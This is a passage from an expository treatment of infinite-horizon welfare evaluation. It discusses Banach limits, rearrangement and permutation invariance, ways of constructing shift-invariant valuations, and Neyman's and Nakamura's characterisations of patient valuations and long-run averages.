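If a rearrangement moves no entry more than a fixed number K of places, every Banach limit gives the rearranged stream the same value as the original. Such a rearrangement changes which entries fall in a window only near the window's two ends, so its effect on the window's average vanishes as the window grows. For example, exchanging each even date with the odd date after it has K = 1.

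*Infinity in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives a case with K = 2, comparing (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) with (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). The second stream is a reordering of the first, but it also has one more good date and is nowhere worse. Its cumulative total is higher by 1 from the second date onward, so a rule that compares cumulative totals ranks it higher. The entry concludes that no theory can both rank such improvements higher and treat infinite reorderings as equally good. Banach limits assign ½ to both streams, so in this case neither the reordering nor the improvement changes the value.

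Marinacci also identifies a larger class of rearrangements that leave the value unchanged. If all Banach limits give a set of dates the same weight, that weight is the set's *Banach density*. A rearrangement leaves the value unchanged if, for every level of welfare, the set of dates with at least that level has a Banach density and the rearrangement preserves it. Preserving ordinary long-run shares is not enough. In the stream with gaps, the zeros have a long-run share of zero. Moving them to the dates 1, 2, 4, 8, … keeps their share at zero but breaks up the gaps, and every Banach limit values the new stream at 1.

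### Should the order of time matter?

Ramsey objected to discounting because he thought a generation's position in time should not affect how much its welfare counts. In *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, Goodman and Lederman (2024) argue that finite anonymity does not fully capture this idea, because rules that depend on the order of generations can satisfy finite anonymity. They also point out that if infinitely many people lived in the same generation, time would not put them in any order. They are criticizing rules that compare cumulative totals, but the argument applies equally to Banach limits.

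Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, show that how a population ranks can depend on the order in which its members are listed. Suppose the entries of (1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, …) belong to people who have no natural order. Listing the same people differently gives (−1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, …). Comparing cumulative totals ranks this population above one in which everyone has zero welfare if we use the first list, but below it if we use the second. Banach limits also reverse the ranking, because they assign ⅓ to the first list and −⅓ to the second. Lauwers and Vallentyne conclude that relying on one particular numbering is arbitrary when the things numbered have no natural order.

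For such cases they propose a rule that needs no numbering. It compares two populations made up of the same people by adding up all the gains in moving from one to the other and, separately, all the losses. If at least one total is finite, the larger total determines which population is better. If both are infinite, the rule does not rank the populations. The rule slightly strengthens a principle that Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan defended in 1997.

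Goodman and Lederman derive the same rule from *Permutation Invariance*, which requires that if one stream is at least as good as another, it remains so when both are rearranged in the same way. This is weaker than requiring every stream to be as good as its rearrangements, but Banach limits still violate it. The stream with gains at every second date is worth ½, so it ranks above a constant stream of ⅓. A rearrangement that moves the gains to every fourth date lowers the first stream's value to ¼ and leaves the constant stream unchanged, which reverses the ranking.

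No other linear, monotone and normalised valuation V satisfies Permutation Invariance either. Each stream x is as good as the constant stream at the level V(x). Rearranging both streams leaves the constant one unchanged, so Permutation Invariance would make the rearranged x as good as x. V would then assign the same value to every rearrangement of a stream, which is impossible.

Anyone who accepts Permutation Invariance must therefore give up linear valuations, and anyone who also accepts strong Pareto must leave some streams unranked. Goodman and Lederman accept this incompleteness. For streams with finitely many welfare levels, they prove that no ranking satisfying both principles makes more comparisons than the rule of gains and losses, provided that mixing each of two streams with a third in equal proportions never reverses their order. Lauwers and Vallentyne had defended the rule's incompleteness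 with a condition about transfers from people with positive welfare to people with negative welfare. Goodman and Lederman show that this condition, as stated, contradicts the rule, but works if restricted to comparisons with a population at zero welfare.

The rule's failure to rank some streams is a serious weakness. Suppose one stream has welfare 0 at the dates 1, 10, 100, 1,000, … and welfare 1 at all others, while a second has welfare 1 at those dates and 0 at all others. Moving from the second to the first brings infinitely many gains and infinitely many losses, so the rule cannot rank them. No other rule that satisfies Permutation Invariance can prefer the first stream either, because the same rearrangement of dates turns each stream into the other. Every Banach limit values the first stream at 1 and the second at 0. It is hard to believe that a future that is almost always good is no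 better than one that is almost always bad, and this seems the best reason for letting the order of dates count.

Lauwers and Vallentyne's view allows that reply. They accept that points in time have a natural order, and hold that where such structure exists, only relistings that preserve it matter. Moving gains from every second date to every fourth changes the distances between the gains, so their objection does not apply if dates carry the value.

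However, they consider people the most natural bearers of value in moral theory, and the choice of bearer can matter a great deal. Jonsson (2021) notes that in infinite worlds the Pareto principle applied to times conflicts with the same principle applied to persons. For example, suppose two worlds contain the same immortal people, numbered 0, 1, 2, …. In the first, person n is unhappy before date n and happy ever after. In the second, person n is happy before date n and unhappy ever after. The first world is better for everyone, but at every date it has only finitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones, while the second has the reverse.

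This conflict cannot arise in a utility stream, where each generation has its own date, but the stream's value still depends on whether its entries stand for generations or years. Suppose good and bad generations alternate, with good ones lasting 20 years and bad ones 40. Every Banach limit gives the stream the value ½ if each entry stands for a generation, and ⅓ if each entry stands for a year.

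Defenders of Banach limits can say that these limits use the order of time only to measure how common good dates are. The even numbers make up half of all whole numbers only when the numbers are in their usual order, and nobody concludes that some numbers are favoured over others. This answers the charge that Banach limits favour a generation for being early or late, but it does not explain why people should be counted in order of birth. Someone who thinks that only people matter, not their dates, can still reject the resulting frequencies as arbitrary.

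## Constructing a Banach limit without exponential discounting

A Banach limit has to satisfy conditions on every bounded stream at once. Such conditions can conflict, as they do for indifference to all rearrangements, but shift invariance causes no such conflict. One way to construct a shift-invariant valuation is to discount exponentially and let the discount factor approach 1, so that a shift matters less and less. There are other starting points, and exponential weights lead to only some of the Banach limits. Every construction includes a step that guarantees something exists without showing how to find it.

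A useful test case is the *doubling stream*, whose welfare alternates between 0 and 1 in stretches that keep doubling in length. Welfare is 0 at date 0, 1 at date 1, 0 at dates 2 and 3, 1 at dates 4 to 7, 0 at dates 8 to 15, and so on. Welfare is 1 at 21 of the first 64 dates, an average of 0.328, and at 85 of the first 128, an average of 0.664. The running average keeps moving between values close to ⅓ and ⅔, so the stream has no long-run average.

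### Extending the long-run average

Nakamura starts with the streams that do have a long-run average. On these streams the average is already a linear valuation L, and the task is to extend it to all the others without losing linearity. The Hahn–Banach theorem makes this possible if there is a suitable upper bound. Let p(x) be the upper limit of the running averages of x. It equals L(x) wherever the long-run average exists, p(x + y) is never more than p(x) + p(y), and doubling a stream doubles p. (Nakamura's own bound uses only the running averages at multiples of k dates and then lets k grow. For bounded streams this gives the same number, because k extra dates hardly affect an average over a long period.)

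The extension adds one stream at a time. Suppose we assign the doubling stream z the value v. If c is a stream with a long-run average and a is any number, linearity requires c + az to be worth L(c) + av, which must not exceed p(c + az). Because the running averages of c converge, p(c + az) equals L(c) + p(az), so the requirement reduces to av ≤ p(az). This holds for all positive a when v is at most ⅔ and for all negative a when v is at least ⅓, so v can be any number from ⅓ to ⅔.

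Each choice restricts later ones. If the next stream happens to be the sum of z and some stream with a long-run average, its value is already settled. But the choices never lead to a dead end. Let L now stand for the valuation built so far, and let y be the next stream. Its value must be at least L(c′) − p(c′ − y) and at most p(c + y) − L(c), for all streams c and c′ that already have values. These requirements are compatible because

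L(c) + L(c′) = L(c + c′) ≤ p(c + c′) ≤ p(c + y) + p(c′ − y)

No infinite sequence of such steps reaches every stream. The Hahn–Banach theorem, whose proof uses the axiom of choice, guarantees that an extension V to every stream exists but does not describe one.

Applying the bound V ≤ p to −x shows that V(x) is never below the lower limit of the running averages of x. V is therefore monotone and normalised. It is also shift invariant. If Sx is the shift of x, the first T entries of x − Sx sum to x₀ − x_T, because the other terms cancel. Their average, (x₀ − x_T)/T, tends to zero, so V(x − Sx) = 0 and V(x) = V(Sx).

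Other starting points give other Banach limits. *Applications of Convex Analysis within Mathematics* (2013) sketches a proof by Sucheston that starts from the convergent streams alone and uses the limit of the highest window averages as the upper bound. This bound is looser, so it allows the doubling stream any value from 0 to 1 and does not force V to agree with the long-run average.

One can also start from shift invariance itself, as *Topological Invariant Means on Locally Compact Groups* (Hopfensperger, 2021) does, by giving every difference x − Sx the value 0 and every constant stream its own level. These values would contradict each other if the constant stream of ones were such a difference, or if such differences came arbitrarily close to it. This cannot happen, because if x − Sx were at least a fixed positive amount, such as 0.01, at every date, x would fall by at least that amount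 at every step, which no bounded stream can do. Each difference therefore has entries that are negative or arbitrarily close to zero, so its distance from the stream of ones is at least 1. The Hahn–Banach theorem then extends these values to all streams so that no stream is worth more than the highest absolute value among its entries.

The extension is also monotone. If the entries of x lie between 0 and 1, subtracting x from the constant stream of ones gives a stream whose entries also lie between 0 and 1. This new stream is worth at most 1, so x is worth at least 0. Banach's 1932 proof also relied on his extension theorem, and *The ultrafilter* notes that ultrafilters appeared only a few years later.

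### Running averages along an ultrafilter

A non-principal ultrafilter, which specifies which sets of horizons T count as large, can replace the extension theorem. The running averages of a bounded stream x all lie in some interval. Halving this interval splits the horizons into two sets, according to which half contains their running average, and exactly one of these sets is large. We keep the half corresponding to the large set and repeat the process. The intervals shrink to a single number, which is the limit of the running averages along the ultrafilter, and we define V(x) as this limit.

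The averaging has to come first, because limits along an ultrafilter are not shift-invariant. Averaging first makes the result shift-invariant because the running averages of x and Sx over T dates differ by (x₀ − x_T)/T. The absolute value of this difference is at most 2·sup|x|/T, where sup|x| is the least upper bound of the absolute values of the entries of x, so it tends to zero as T grows. *Non-trivial translation-invariant valuations on L∞* (2015) uses the same method in continuous time, and *Vector-Valued Banach Limits and Vector-Valued Almost Convergence* uses it for streams whose entries are vectors.

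The ultrafilter is the only object in this construction that nobody can specify, and it determines every value. If it contains the set of horizons 4, 16, 64, …, the doubling stream is worth ⅓. If it contains the set 2, 8, 32, …, the stream is worth ⅔. If it contains neither set, the value can also lie between ⅓ and ⅔.

### Weights that change slowly from date to date

Running averages give equal weight to the first T dates and none to the rest. Many other ordinary weights would serve as well. Let w₀, w₁, w₂, … be non-negative weights that add up to one, and let V_w(x) be the weighted sum w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. In the shifted stream, the entry x₁ has the weight w₀ instead of w₁, the entry x₂ has w₁ instead of w₂, and so on, while x₀ drops out. Hence

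V_w(x) − V_w(Sx) = w₀x₀ + (w₁ − w₀)x₁ + (w₂ − w₁)x₂ + …

Since no entry exceeds sup|x| in absolute value,

|V_w(x) − V_w(Sx)| ≤ sup|x| · (w₀ + |w₁ − w₀| + |w₂ − w₁| + …)

The *total variation* of the weights is the sum of the absolute changes in weight from each date to the next. Shifting a stream x therefore changes its value by at most sup|x| times the sum of the first weight and the total variation. This bound is the best possible, because it is reached by the stream with a 1 at date 0 and at every later date when the weight rises, and a −1 at every date when it falls. Renault (2013), in *General limit value in Dynamic Programming*, proves a bound of the same form for the best value a decision-maker can attain, and calls the total variation the "impatience" of the weights.

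Suppose n successive dates have a weight of 1/n each and all other dates have a weight of zero. If the n dates start after date 0, the first weight is zero, and the weights rise once by 1/n and fall once by 1/n. If they start at date 0, the first weight is 1/n, and the weights only fall. The sum of the first weight and the total variation is 2/n in both cases. Exponential weights start at 1 − d and fall steadily towards zero, so their total variation is also 1 − d and the sum is 2(1 − d). By this measure, discounting with d = 0.99 is exactly as sensitive to a shift as averaging over 100 successive dates, since both have a sum of 0.02.

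Small weights at single dates are not enough to ensure shift invariance in the limit. Renault gives the example of a weight of 1/k on each of k alternate dates, starting with the first. However large k is, these weights give (1, 0, 1, 0, …) the value 1 and its shift the value 0. The weights alternate between 1/k and 0, so the sum of the first weight and the total variation is always 2. If the weights never increase from one date to the next, however, the total variation equals the first weight, so it is enough for the first weight to become small.

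For any sequence of weights for which the sum tends to zero, the valuations need not converge, but they have a *cluster point*. This is a valuation V such that, for any finite list of streams and any margin of error, infinitely many valuations in the sequence agree with V to within that margin on every stream in the list. Linearity, monotonicity and normalisation each involve only a few streams at a time, so V satisfies all three. If the list includes x and Sx, then V(x) and V(Sx) differ by at most twice the margin plus the effect of a shift under one of the later weights. Both can be made as small as one likes, so V is also shift invariant and is therefore a Banach limit.

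Hopfensperger carries out this argument for equal weights on an initial stretch of dates. A compactness theorem guarantees that a cluster point exists, but this step cannot be made explicit. A nonprincipal ultrafilter on the sequence's indices would also give a cluster point.

The choice of weights affects which Banach limits result, as the doubling stream shows.

| Weights | First weight plus total variation | Possible values of the doubling stream |
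|---|---|---|
| Equal on the first n dates | 2/n | ⅓ to ⅔ |
| Exponential, with d approaching 1 | 2(1 − d) | about 0.497 to 0.503 |
| Proportional to 1/(t + 1) on the first n dates | 2/(1 + ½ + … + 1/n) | ½ |
| Equal on n dates from date 4ⁿ | 2/n | 1 |
| Equal on n dates from date 2 · 4ⁿ | 2/n | 0 |

The discounted value of the doubling stream is d − d² + d⁴ − d⁸ + …. As d approaches 1, this sum stays within 0.003 of ½ but does not converge. Weights proportional to 1/(t + 1) give a value that does converge to ½, because in the long run each good stretch gets the same total weight as the bad stretch that follows it. But these weights become insensitive to a shift very slowly. With a million dates, the first weight and the total variation still add up to 0.14.

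### Windows that start far in the future

The last two rows of the table use windows that start later and later, as the gaps in the previous section do. The n dates starting at 4ⁿ all fall within a good stretch of the doubling stream, and the n dates starting at 2 · 4ⁿ all fall within a bad one. These windows therefore give values that no Banach limit built from the running averages can give.

Such windows leave out most dates, but the difference also arises with windows that cover every date exactly once. Hopfensperger uses date 0, dates 1 and 2, dates 3 to 5, dates 6 to 9, and so on, each window one date longer than the last. Suppose welfare is 1 throughout the first window, 0 throughout the second, and continues to alternate, so the stream begins (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, …). Its long-run average is ½, and every Banach limit built from the running averages gives it that value. But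 its window averages alternate between 1 and 0, so their limit along an ultrafilter is either 1 or 0.

Different ultrafilters yield different Banach limits here. For any two ultrafilters, some collection of windows is large under one but not the other. The stream that is 1 in those windows and 0 elsewhere is then worth 1 under one Banach limit and 0 under the other. There are as many non-principal ultrafilters as sets of real numbers, so there are at least that many Banach limits, a result that Hopfensperger credits to Ching Chou in 1969.

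Which dates receive the most weight can also matter for decisions. Renault constructs a decision problem in which the best attainable average over the first n dates tends to ½, but the best weighted average under another family of weights, whose total variation also tends to zero, is always 1.

Constructions without exponential weights can still produce every Banach limit. For streams that are infinite in both past and future, Hopfensperger's results imply that every shift-invariant valuation is a limit of unweighted averages over finite sets of dates. The limit may have to be taken along a *net*, a generalisation of a sequence.

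### Fixed points

Removing date 0 and rescaling the other weights leaves both exponential weights and Banach limits unchanged, as the previous section explained. One can therefore look for a Banach limit among the fixed points of this map, which Dong-Xuan and Bich use in their proofs. For ordinary weights p₀, p₁, p₂, … it is

s(p) = (p₁, p₂, p₃, …)/(1 − p₀)

Equal weights on three dates are not a fixed point, since the map turns (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, …) into (½, ½, 0, …) and then into (1, 0, 0, …). The map is undefined at (1, 0, 0, …) because it divides by 1 − p₀, which is zero there. Dong-Xuan and Bich treat this case separately, as exponential discounting with d = 0.

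By the Schauder–Tychonoff theorem, a continuous map from a non-empty, compact and convex set into itself has a fixed point. The discount structures form such a set if two of them count as close whenever they give nearly the same values to some finite list of streams. Compactness again makes the argument non-explicit.

But the fixed point may not be a Banach limit. Dong-Xuan and Bich prove that the only other possibility is exponential weights, and they want both kinds for their ranking rule. Anyone looking for a Banach limit has to restrict the map to purely finitely additive weights, because otherwise the theorem may give only exponential discounting.

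The restricted map meets the conditions of the theorem. The set is nonempty because it contains ultrafilter weights. It is convex, and it is compact because weights of zero at single dates remain zero in the limit. The map sends the set into itself without rescaling, so every fixed point is a Banach limit.

Such a strong theorem is not necessary here. One can take any purely finitely additive weights, such as those of an ultrafilter, and average the values they give to a stream and its first n − 1 shifts. Shifting the stream once more changes this average by at most 2·sup|x|/n, so any cluster point of these averages as n grows is a Banach limit. This repeats the earlier argument about windows, with ultrafilter weights in place of a single starting date.

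### Why no single sequence of horizons is enough

Valuing every stream at the limit of its running averages along one fixed sequence of horizons would be simpler than using ultrafilters and cluster points, but it fails because, for any such sequence, some stream of zeros and ones has running averages that don't converge along it. The method does work for some streams. With the horizons 4, 16, 64, …, for example, it values the doubling stream at ⅓.

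To build such a stream, pick horizons n₁, n₂, n₃, … from the sequence so that each is at least ten times the one before. Let welfare be 0 before date n₁, 1 from n₁ until just before n₂, 0 from n₂ until just before n₃, and so on. At horizon n₂, at least nine tenths of the dates so far have had welfare 1, and at n₃ at least nine tenths have had welfare 0. This pattern repeats at later horizons, so the running averages along the original sequence are at least 0.9 infinitely often and at most 0.1 infinitely often.

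Taking every second horizon from 4, 16, 64, … gives 4, 64, 1,024, 16,384 and so on. Welfare is then 1 at dates 4 to 63, 0 at dates 64 to 1,023, and 1 again at dates 1,024 to 16,383. Average welfare is 0.94 at horizon 64, 0.06 at 1,024 and 0.94 at 16,384.

Other sequences of weightings also fail to give every bounded stream a limit if the weight on each date tends to zero. *Contributions of Issai Schur to Analysis* (2007) sets out Schur's condition for every bounded stream to have a limit. It requires, among other things, a date N such that every weighting in the sequence places less than half of its total weight on dates after N. Every weighting then places more than half on the dates up to N. This is a contradiction, because the combined weight on those finitely many dates tends to zero.

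Hugo Steinhaus proved that every such method fails on some stream of zeros and ones. *Tauberian theorems for ordinary convergence* (2020) proves the stronger result that, for some such stream, the weighted values do not even converge statistically. The method would therefore still fail if we allowed exceptions at a vanishing share of the horizons.

Nevertheless, for any list of bounded streams, even an infinite one, we can find a single sequence of horizons along which every listed stream's running averages converge. We first choose a sequence of horizons along which the first stream's running averages converge. From these, we choose a subsequence that also works for the second stream, and so on. We then take one horizon from each selection in turn, always later than the one before. From some point on, these horizons all belong to the selection made for any given stream on the list, so its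 running averages converge along them. This method cannot cover all bounded streams at once because no list contains them all.

The streams that a computer program could generate form a list, so some sequence of horizons works for all of them. But no program could generate such a sequence. If one could, the recipe above would turn it into a program for a stream on which the sequence fails.

### Infinitely large horizons

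Abraham Robinson's nonstandard analysis adds infinitely large and infinitely small numbers to the ordinary ones. In a common version, a sequence of ordinary numbers represents each new number, and two sequences represent the same number if they agree on a set of positions that is large according to a chosen ultrafilter. For example, the sequence (4, 16, 64, …) represents an infinitely large whole number N.

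*Euler's Series for Sine and Cosine. An Interpretation in Nonstandard Analysis* (2023) explains how to add up N terms when N is an infinite number represented by a sequence of ordinary numbers. The finite sums up to each number in the sequence represent the infinite sum. Similarly, if the sequence is 4, 16, 64, …, the averages over the first 4, 16, 64, … dates represent the average welfare over the first N dates. For a bounded stream x, this average is infinitely close to exactly one real number, which can serve as V(x). Shifting the stream by one date changes the average by (x₀ − x_N)/N, which is infinitely small, so V is a Banach limit. *Short introduction to Nonstandard Analysis* also uses nonstandard methods to construct Banach limits.

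An infinitely large horizon gives a value even to a stream whose running averages oscillate along 4, 16, 64, …, because the ultrafilter determines whether the high averages or the low ones count. The non-explicit step is now part of constructing the numbers. *Limit of the Solutions for the Finite Horizon Problems* (2008) applies the same device to economic planning. It solves a consumption and investment problem up to an infinitely large horizon, then rounds the solution to ordinary numbers. If the finite-horizon solutions converge, the result agrees with their limit.

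The value still depends on the choice of infinite horizon. The average of the doubling stream is infinitely close to ⅓ over the first N dates but infinitely close to ⅔ over the first 2N dates.

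## Tying the value to long-run averages

Shift invariance alone does not keep a valuation close to the running averages. For example, averaging over the windows that start at date 4ⁿ gives a Banach limit that values the doubling stream at 1 and so ranks it above a constant stream of 0.9.

That ranking is hard to defend. The running average of the doubling stream never rises above ⅔, so the constant stream has the higher cumulative total after every date. After a million dates, the total is 900,000 for the constant stream and 349,525 for the doubling stream, and the lead eventually exceeds any bound.

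### Comparing cumulative totals

Neyman (2023), in *Additive valuations of streams of payoffs*, excludes such rankings with a *cumulative-total principle*. If the total welfare of x over the first T dates is at least that of y for every T, then x must be at least as good as y. This implies monotonicity, and also that a gain at one date is at least as good as the same gain at a later date. Exponential discounting satisfies the principle, as do all other countably additive weights that never increase from one date to the next, because such weights amount to a mixture of averages over the first T dates for different values of T.

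Neyman calls this the time value of money principle and considers it natural when saving costs nothing. Someone who receives the payments in x and can store money for free can spend according to y and never run short. But a generation cannot save its happiness for later ones, so this argument has little force for welfare. A better argument is that if x has the higher total at every date, x would have been the better history whenever the world ended. It would be odd if y were better only because the world never ends. The principle permits but does not require a preference for earlier generations.

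### Patient valuations

Let μ_T(x) be the average welfare over the first T dates. A *patient valuation* is a linear valuation V that satisfies

lim inf μ_T(x) ≤ V(x) ≤ lim sup μ_T(x), as T → ∞

for every bounded stream x. The two bounds are the lower and upper limits of the running averages. Neyman defines patience differently, by requiring the cumulative-total principle and a total weight of one for the dates from n on, however large n is. His Theorem 2 proves that the two definitions are equivalent.

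The doubling stream shows how the proof works. Its cumulative total is always below that of a constant stream of ⅔, so its value is at most ⅔ by the principle. The lower bound comes from a comparison with a constant stream of ⅓. After 4, 16 or 64 dates, the doubling stream's total is 1, 5 or 21, which is always ⅓ less than the constant stream's total. Raising welfare at date 0 from 0 to ⅓ makes up this shortfall at every horizon. Since date 0 has weight zero, the change does not affect the value, which must therefore be at least ⅓.

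The same argument works for any bounded stream x. If c is above the upper limit of x's running averages, the constant stream c has a higher total than x from some horizon on. Its total may be lower at finitely many earlier horizons, but adding a large enough amount at date 0 corrects this without changing the constant stream's value, so V(x) is at most c. Applying this to −x gives the lower bound. Conversely, suppose V always lies between the lower and upper limits of the running averages. If the totals of x are never below those of y, the running averages of x − y are never negative, so V(x − y) is at least 0 and, by linearity, V(x) is at least V(y).

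Neyman's Lemma 2 shows that the bounds are as tight as possible, because for every stream some patient valuation reaches the lower limit and another reaches the upper one. All patient valuations therefore rank x at least as high as y exactly when the lower limit of the running averages of x − y is not negative. The lemma's proof uses the Hahn–Banach theorem, as in the previous section.

Every patient valuation is a Banach limit, but not every Banach limit is a patient valuation, as the doubling stream shows. The range of values that Banach limits give a stream depends on windows starting at any date, while the range for patient valuations depends only on windows starting at date 0. Starting at date 0 does not favour the present, since dropping the first million entries leaves both limits unchanged.

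The narrower range settles many cases. With probability one, all patient valuations give a stream of fair coin tosses the value ½. They also agree on the civilisation whose welfare is ½ + ½ sin √t. They disagree if the cycles lengthen in proportion to the time already passed. With welfare ½ + ½ sin(ln(t + 1)), for example, the running averages swing between limits of about 0.146 and 0.854. They also disagree on the doubling stream, where each stretch from date 1 on is exactly as long as all of earlier history.

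One might hope to replace the cumulative-total principle with the simpler condition that a gain at one date is at least as good as the same gain at the next. Purely finitely additive weights satisfy this condition trivially, since a gain at a single date is worth nothing. Neyman's Lemma 3 shows that it is too weak. Let z be the doubling stream, and follow each of its entries with an equal loss:

(z₀, −z₀, z₁, −z₁, …) = (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 1, −1, …)

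The cumulative total is always 0 or 1, so by the principle this stream is at least as good as a stream of zeros. Choose a patient valuation that gives z the value ⅓ and another that gives it ⅔. Apply the first to the entries at even dates and the second to the entries at odd dates, and average the results. This rule is linear, monotone and normalised, and it gives every date weight zero. But it values the stream at ½ × ⅓ − ½ × ⅔ = −⅙, which is less than the 0 it assigns to a stream of zeros.

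Shift invariance would have prevented this mistake. The stream equals its cumulative totals minus the same totals delayed by one date, so every Banach limit values it at 0. The comparison between the doubling stream and the constant 0.9 is a stronger example because shift invariance does not prevent the mistake there.

### The catching-up criterion

Economists compared cumulative totals long before Neyman. Under the *catching-up criterion*, x is at least as good as y if, from some date onward, the cumulative total of x is at least that of y. Nakamura traces the criterion to 1965 papers on economic growth by Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker.

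The names vary. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, call this rule the overtaking criterion and keep the other name for David Gale's 1967 version, which also allows a shortfall that shrinks to zero. The two versions rank (0, ½, ¼, ⅛, …) and (1, 0, 0, 0, …) differently. The running totals of the first stream approach 1 but never reach it, so this rule ranks the second stream strictly higher, while Gale's version ranks the two equally.

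Neyman shows that a normalised linear valuation is patient exactly when it never ranks x below y if x is at least as good by this criterion. Suppose a valuation meets this condition, and let c be any number below the lower limit of the running averages of x. The total of x then exceeds that of the constant stream c at all late dates, so x must be worth at least c. The converse follows from the bounds, since the lower limit of the running averages of x − y cannot be negative if the total of x is at least that of y at every late date.

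Unlike a patient valuation, the criterion leaves some pairs of streams unranked. For example, the doubling stream and a constant stream of ½ alternate forever in which has the larger running total. The constant stream leads by 32 to 21 after 64 dates, and the doubling stream leads by 85 to 64 after 128.

Patient valuations rank every pair of sequences, but they treat some pairs as equally good that the catching-up criterion ranks strictly. One such pair is (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and its shift. The criterion ranks the first strictly higher because its total is higher after every odd number of dates and equal after every even number. No valuation that satisfies Neyman's conditions can preserve all of the criterion's strict rankings. If date 0 has weight zero, a gain at date 0 alone doesn't change the value. If date 0 has positive weight, a loss of 1 there outweighs a gain of 2 at a sufficiently late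 date, because the weights of single dates tend to zero. By the criterion, this change is an improvement, because the total is higher from the later date on.

### Rearrangements over relatively short distances

Patient valuations can also be characterised by impartiality, without comparing totals. According to Neyman, Lauwers proved in *Time-neutrality and linearity* (1995) that a linear, monotone and normalised valuation is patient exactly when it is indifferent to every rearrangement π for which π(t)/t tends to 1. Here π(t) is the original date of the entry moved to date t.

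Every Banach limit assigns the same value to a sequence after a rearrangement that moves no entry more than a fixed number of places. Lauwers's condition extends this requirement to rearrangements in which the distance grows, provided that it becomes negligible relative to the date. For example, if the distance grows like the square root of the date, an entry near date 1,000,000 might move 1,000 places and an entry near date 1,000,000,000 about 32,000.

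Such rearrangements cannot change the limits of the running averages. When T is large, the only entries that move across date T come from dates close to it, relative to the size of T, so their share of the first T entries shrinks to zero as T grows. Every patient valuation must therefore assign a stream the same value before and after such a rearrangement.

The stream with rare gaps shows why the condition excludes other Banach limits. In that stream, n zeros in a row start at date 4ⁿ, and some Banach limits value it at 0. Spacing those zeros n dates apart takes up only n² dates, and n²/4ⁿ tends to zero, so Lauwers's condition requires indifference between the two streams. In the new stream, long windows contain few zeros wherever they start, so every Banach limit values it at 1. The original stream must then also be worth 1, which is its long-run average. No permitted rearrangement can mix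 the good and bad stretches of the doubling stream in this way, because that would mean moving entries by a fixed fraction of their dates.

This is a better foundation for patient valuations than costless saving. It includes no preference for earlier dates, and it extends an indifference that all Banach limits already have, though it still depends on the order of dates.

### Axioms for the long-run average

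Neyman and Lauwers characterise valuations of all bounded streams. Nakamura begins with only the streams that have a long-run average and asks which principles lead to ranking them by that average. Three of his axioms are finite anonymity, uniform Pareto, and continuity with respect to changes that are uniformly small across dates. A fourth, *one-generation additivity*, requires that adding the same amount to one generation's welfare in two streams never changes how those streams rank against each other.

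The fifth axiom, *mean consistency*, links infinite streams to finite horizons. For a horizon T, it alters two streams x and y by keeping the first T entries of each and replacing every later entry with the average of those T entries. If the altered x is at least as good as the altered y for every sufficiently large T, then x must be at least as good as y. Earlier authors usually gave both streams the same tail instead. That would not work here, because a ranking that ignores any finite number of dates would treat the two altered streams as equally good at every horizon, and the axiom would then make all streams equally good.

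By Theorem 1, the only complete ranking that satisfies all five axioms is the ranking by long-run average. The main step is to show that moving welfare from one generation to another leaves a stream equally good. For example, take (3, 1, 2, 2, …) and (2, 2, 2, 2, …). Adding 1 to the second entry of each gives (3, 2, 2, 2, …) and (2, 3, 2, 2, …), which are equally good by finite anonymity. One-generation additivity lets us subtract the 1 again, so the original streams are equally good too.

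Such transfers can level the first T entries of an altered stream, which makes the whole stream constant at their average. If x has a higher long-run average than y, the constant for x is higher than the constant for y at every large T, so mean consistency implies that x is ranked at least as high as y. The ranking is strict because the same argument works after a small reduction in x at every date, and uniform Pareto implies that x is ranked above the reduced stream. By continuity, streams with equal long-run averages are ranked equally.

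Nakamura concedes that mean consistency is open to criticism because it fills in the missing generations with an average. But the axiom does not by itself imply the conclusion, since ranking streams by their greatest lower bound satisfies it and every other axiom except one-generation additivity. Ranking streams by the lower limit of their entries violates only mean consistency. It places (1, 0, 1, 0, …) below a constant stream of ⅓, although the average of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) over the first T dates is at least ½ for every T.

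A more serious problem is that early generations may not be a fair guide to later ones. If a stream has a long-run average, the average so far eventually becomes a good estimate of it. In the doubling stream, the average so far never settles, because each new stretch is long enough to shift it substantially.

A second list of axioms leads to the same ranking. It replaces finite anonymity and one-generation additivity with similar conditions on repeating streams. Its consistency axiom compares streams by repeating their first T entries forever, instead of filling in the average. The axiom applies if this comparison favours x whenever T is a multiple of some number k.

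### From some streams to all bounded ones

To value the remaining streams, Nakamura strengthens additivity. *Full additivity* requires that adding the same stream to both x and y never changes their ranking. Theorem 4 replaces one-generation additivity in the first list with this axiom. The rankings of all bounded streams that satisfy the new list are exactly those given by one of Neyman's patient valuations, which are the linear valuations that lie between the lower and upper limits of the running averages.

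Theorem 5 makes the corresponding change to the second list and arrives at the bounds

sup_k lim inf μ_kT(x) ≤ V(x) ≤ inf_k lim sup μ_kT(x)

where the limits are taken as T grows. The lower bound is the least upper bound, over all whole numbers k, of the lower limits of the averages at horizons k, 2k, 3k and so on. Nakamura describes these bounds as more stringent than those in Theorem 4. For bounded streams they are the same, because fewer than k extra dates hardly affect the average at a late horizon, as the previous section noted. At horizon T they change it by at most 2k · sup|x|/T, which is 0.0002 for welfare between −1 and 1, k = 100 and a million dates. Theorems 4 and 5 therefore describe the same valuations.

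When the weaker additivity axioms replace full additivity, each list also admits non-linear rules on the set of all bounded streams. One such rule values every stream at the lower limit of its running averages. It gives ⅓ to both the doubling stream and its mirror image, which swaps the good and bad dates, although the two streams add up to a constant 1.

Nakamura proves that the rules allowed by the first list respect the catching-up criterion and that those allowed by the second respect a fixed-step version, which compares totals only at multiples of some k. The two classes of rules are the same, although Nakamura leaves open whether either contains the other, sees a trade-off between them, and suggests that neither does.

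Suppose x is at least as good as y by the fixed-step version. Between multiples of k, x's total can fall behind y's by no more than a fixed amount. Adding any positive constant, however small, to x at every date eventually makes up for this shortfall, so the improved x is at least as good as y by the ordinary criterion. By continuity, a rule that respects the ordinary criterion must then rank x itself at least as high as y.

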